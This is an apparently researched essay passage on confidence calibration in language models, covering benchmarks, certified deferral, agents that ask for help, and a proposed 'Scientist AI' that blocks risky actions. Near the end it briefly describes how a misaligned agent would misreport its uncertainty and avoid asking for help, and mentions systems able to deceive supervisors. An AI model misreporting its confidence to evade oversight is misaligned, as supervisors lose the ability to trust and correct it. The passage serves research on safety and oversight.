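Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 very hard questions from specialists that Phan, Gatti and colleagues published in 2025, measures calibration more directly. Each model states a confidence from 0 to 100% with its answer. The published calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. In the first results, every model got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had a calibration error above 80%, which means the models were highly confident in answers that were nearly always wrong.

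Some of that gap arises because the exam's creators mostly kept questions that leading models had failed. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right. If an exam keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the exam is zero and its calibration error is 80%, although it was perfectly calibrated on the full set. The gap still partly reflects a weakness in the models, because a model that could identify very hard questions would have given low confidence on them from the start. But the exam's calibration error does not measure how overconfident a model would be on ordinary questions.

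### Exam questions as a sample of use

The 2019 benchmark of distorted photographs showed that calibration on familiar images does not carry over to changed ones. Language models raise a similar question, whether calibration on exam questions carries over to the requests people make. Exam questions have definite, short answers, often one of four letters, while a person may ask for a contract summary, advice about a symptom or a travel plan, and may leave out facts that the answer depends on. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* reports calibration only for multiple choice and describes measuring it for longer answers as an open problem.

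Results also vary between exams. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) fitted a temperature for Qwen2.5-7B on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the best temperature was 0.97, so the model's stated confidence needed almost no correction. On TruthfulQA it was 8.94, which lowers a stated confidence of 95% to about 58%. A correction fitted on one exam can therefore be badly wrong for another, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a conversation about a contract.

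Faults in the benchmarks add to the uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions, and in 57% of those on virology. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with 99% confidence looks overconfident. Shen found that the right option came first in all 817 questions of the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA that he used. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and it scored 24.8% after Shen shuffled the options.

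The problem of 2019 recurs, but it is now harder to measure. Ovadia and colleagues could blur a photograph and still know its label, but a long answer to an open question may have no agreed label. Developers would need people to judge a random sample of real conversations before they could compare confidence with accuracy in use.

### Certified deferral for small models

Shen mainly studied whether a small language model can decide when to pass a question to a person. Organisations run such models on their own computers to keep data private or save money, but the models are much weaker than the leading ones. He tested eleven models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, giving 22 model-task pairs.

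The model answers 200 questions whose answers are known and rates its confidence in each of its answers as a whole number from 0 to 100. The developer corrects these scores with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by one fitted number and adds another. The developer then sets the threshold much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers in 2017, choosing the lowest one at which an upper bound on the error rate is within the permitted limit. If no threshold meets the limit, the model must pass every question to a person.

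The bound holds with 95% confidence. Shen could certify only three of the 22 pairs at a permitted error rate of 20%. The table shows the results of applying those three pairs' thresholds to new questions from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
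| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The error rates are well within the limit, but deferral contributed little to the first two because the models answered nearly everything. It contributed more on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 21.5% of all questions and 14.2% of those it did not defer, though it deferred more than half.

With a permitted error rate of 10%, Shen could certify none of them, partly because there were so few labelled questions. With 20 possible thresholds, a model that kept all 200 questions could get at most 8 wrong (4%) and still keep the bound within 10%. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on about 8% of the science questions, which would be about 16 in 200. If that is its true error rate, it would need roughly 1,800 labelled questions to have an even chance of passing.

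The other reason is that stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for the 22 pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right with an AUROC of 0.509, so a threshold on its confidence would have filtered out errors little better than chance. Platt scaling can't change this because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

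Platt scaling made the confidence scores accurate on average, which temperature scaling often could not do because it never moves a score from above 50% to below 50%. Gemma3-1B stated very high confidence but answered only 25.5% of the science questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 68.7% without scaling, 26.2% with temperature scaling and 3.0% with Platt scaling.

The certificate assumes that future questions come independently from the same source as the 200. Shen states that it is void if the source changes. When he reused thresholds from ARC-Challenge on TruthfulQA, all five models he tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. An organisation would therefore need its own labelled sample from each task, and a new one whenever the work changed. Both of Shen's benchmarks are multiple choice, so the method is untested on the open-ended questions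 that most people ask an assistant.

### Whether calibration only follows capability

Stated confidence hardly varied with model size in Shen's experiments, with a median between 80% and 100% for every model on both tasks. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this nearly constant level of confidence. A developer who reported the improvement as progress in safety would be reporting an increase in the model's knowledge of science.

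In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' results on many general benchmarks into a single capability score and measured how closely each safety benchmark followed it. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, improving it takes no separate work on safety, and a company could present ordinary progress as safety research. Among measures of confidence, they found that the Brier score followed capability closely, but a binned calibration error did so much less.

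The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. If one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the mean squared error between confidence and correctness is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

Binned calibration error avoids that confusion but can still improve for the wrong reason, as it did for Shen's models. It can also get worse as capability rises, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they compared models before and after post-training. So calibration is not simply a by-product of capability. To show that a change made a model better at judging its own answers, a developer would have to report accuracy, calibration error and AUROC together, and ideally compare models of equal accuracy.

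### Agents and long chains of actions

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Confidence in a single answer refers to whether that answer is right, but an agent's confidence could refer to its next action, the success of the whole task, or the chance of causing harm along the way. Good calibration on one of these does not guarantee good calibration on the others.

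Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, any error ruins the task, and errors at different steps are independent. If it has 99% confidence at each step, its implied confidence in the whole task is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If its steps are right 97% of the time, the task succeeds in about 22% of attempts. The expected calibration error of the single steps is 0.02, which would look excellent on a benchmark. Real agents notice and repair some mistakes, which raises their success rate. But an early mistake can also put them in a situation that their training never covered, making later steps less reliable than the developer's measurements suggest.

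Grading also discourages caution in agents. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software, gives credit only when the fix passes a set of tests. An agent that stops and reports that it is unsure scores the same as one that delivers a broken fix. Kalai and colleagues want explicit confidence targets in this benchmark as well.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut observes that researchers have studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs mostly in settings such as image classification, and much less for agents, where he sees the greatest risks. He wants agents to recognise when they are uncertain, ask a person for help and do nothing drastic in the meantime. One person could then supervise many agents, since each would ask for help only when it needed to.

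In work from 2024 to 2026, Plaut and his collaborators tested the idea in a simple video game called CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learnt to collect it about 95% of the time. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. It had learnt to reach the wall, and nothing in its training had distinguished that goal from collecting the coin. The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when it should do so.

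Two rules for deciding when to ask for help performed best. One asked when the maximum softmax probability, taken over the agent's possible actions, fell below a threshold. The other ignored the agent's confidence and asked at random at each step, so it usually called for help in levels that were taking a long time. Ensembles and a more elaborate detector of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random.

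Plaut calls the success moderate at best. The random rule worked only because running to the wall does no harm in this game, so waiting is safe. An agent about to delete the wrong files would need to stop before acting. Confidence is also a limited signal in such cases, because an agent that has learnt the wrong goal may pursue it with high confidence at every step.

A simpler option is to let an agent quit. In 2025, Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents in simulated high-risk tasks that they could do so. The agents' safety ratings rose noticeably and their helpfulness barely fell. Like Kalai's confidence targets, the instruction elicits a decision rather than a numerical confidence estimate, so the result shows that agents can be more cautious but doesn't show that their confidence is calibrated.

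### Calibrated probabilities as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives calibrated uncertainty an ambitious role in its proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly, so that the system would not commit to one theory when several fit the data. Gal had similarly averaged over many networks that fitted the same data.

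One use of the Scientist AI would be to check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the action would be blocked if that probability exceeded a fixed limit. This is a reject option applied to actions, and its value depends on the estimates being roughly right near the limit.

The proposal is hardest to test for rare, catastrophic harms. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 comparable actions without a harmful outcome, and nobody can collect such a record for the catastrophes that concern Bengio and colleagues. Critch and Krueger faced the same problem in 2020 when they considered asking for the probability that a new system is safe to release. The case for the estimates would have to rest on how the system computes them, its record with more common,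 milder harms, and an assumption that milder harms resemble catastrophic ones.

Bengio and colleagues want a system without goals partly because one with goals might slant its answers to serve them. Plaut acknowledges a similar risk for his own agents, writing that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He therefore presents his method as part of training, to be used before an agent acquires misaligned goals, rather than as a way to catch a dishonest agent. He would design the agent to be uncertain about its own objective, which gives it a reason to ask for help. Neither proposal has yet been tested on a system capable enough to deceive its supervisors.

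### How people respond to expressed doubt

A confidence threshold can filter a classifier's predictions, but in a chat the reader has to judge whether to accept an answer. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's replies included a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Small differences in how a system words the same doubt can therefore lead people to different decisions.

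People also gain confidence in an answer from features unrelated to its accuracy. In experiments that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues published in 2025, people who read a language model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. A developer could calibrate a model's internal probabilities perfectly and still mislead its users if the text they read does not convey those probabilities.

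*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to improve the calibration of post-trained models, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Users who have learnt that a model's stated confidence is reliable have less reason to check its answers. The paper recommends human oversight and separate verification where the stakes are high.
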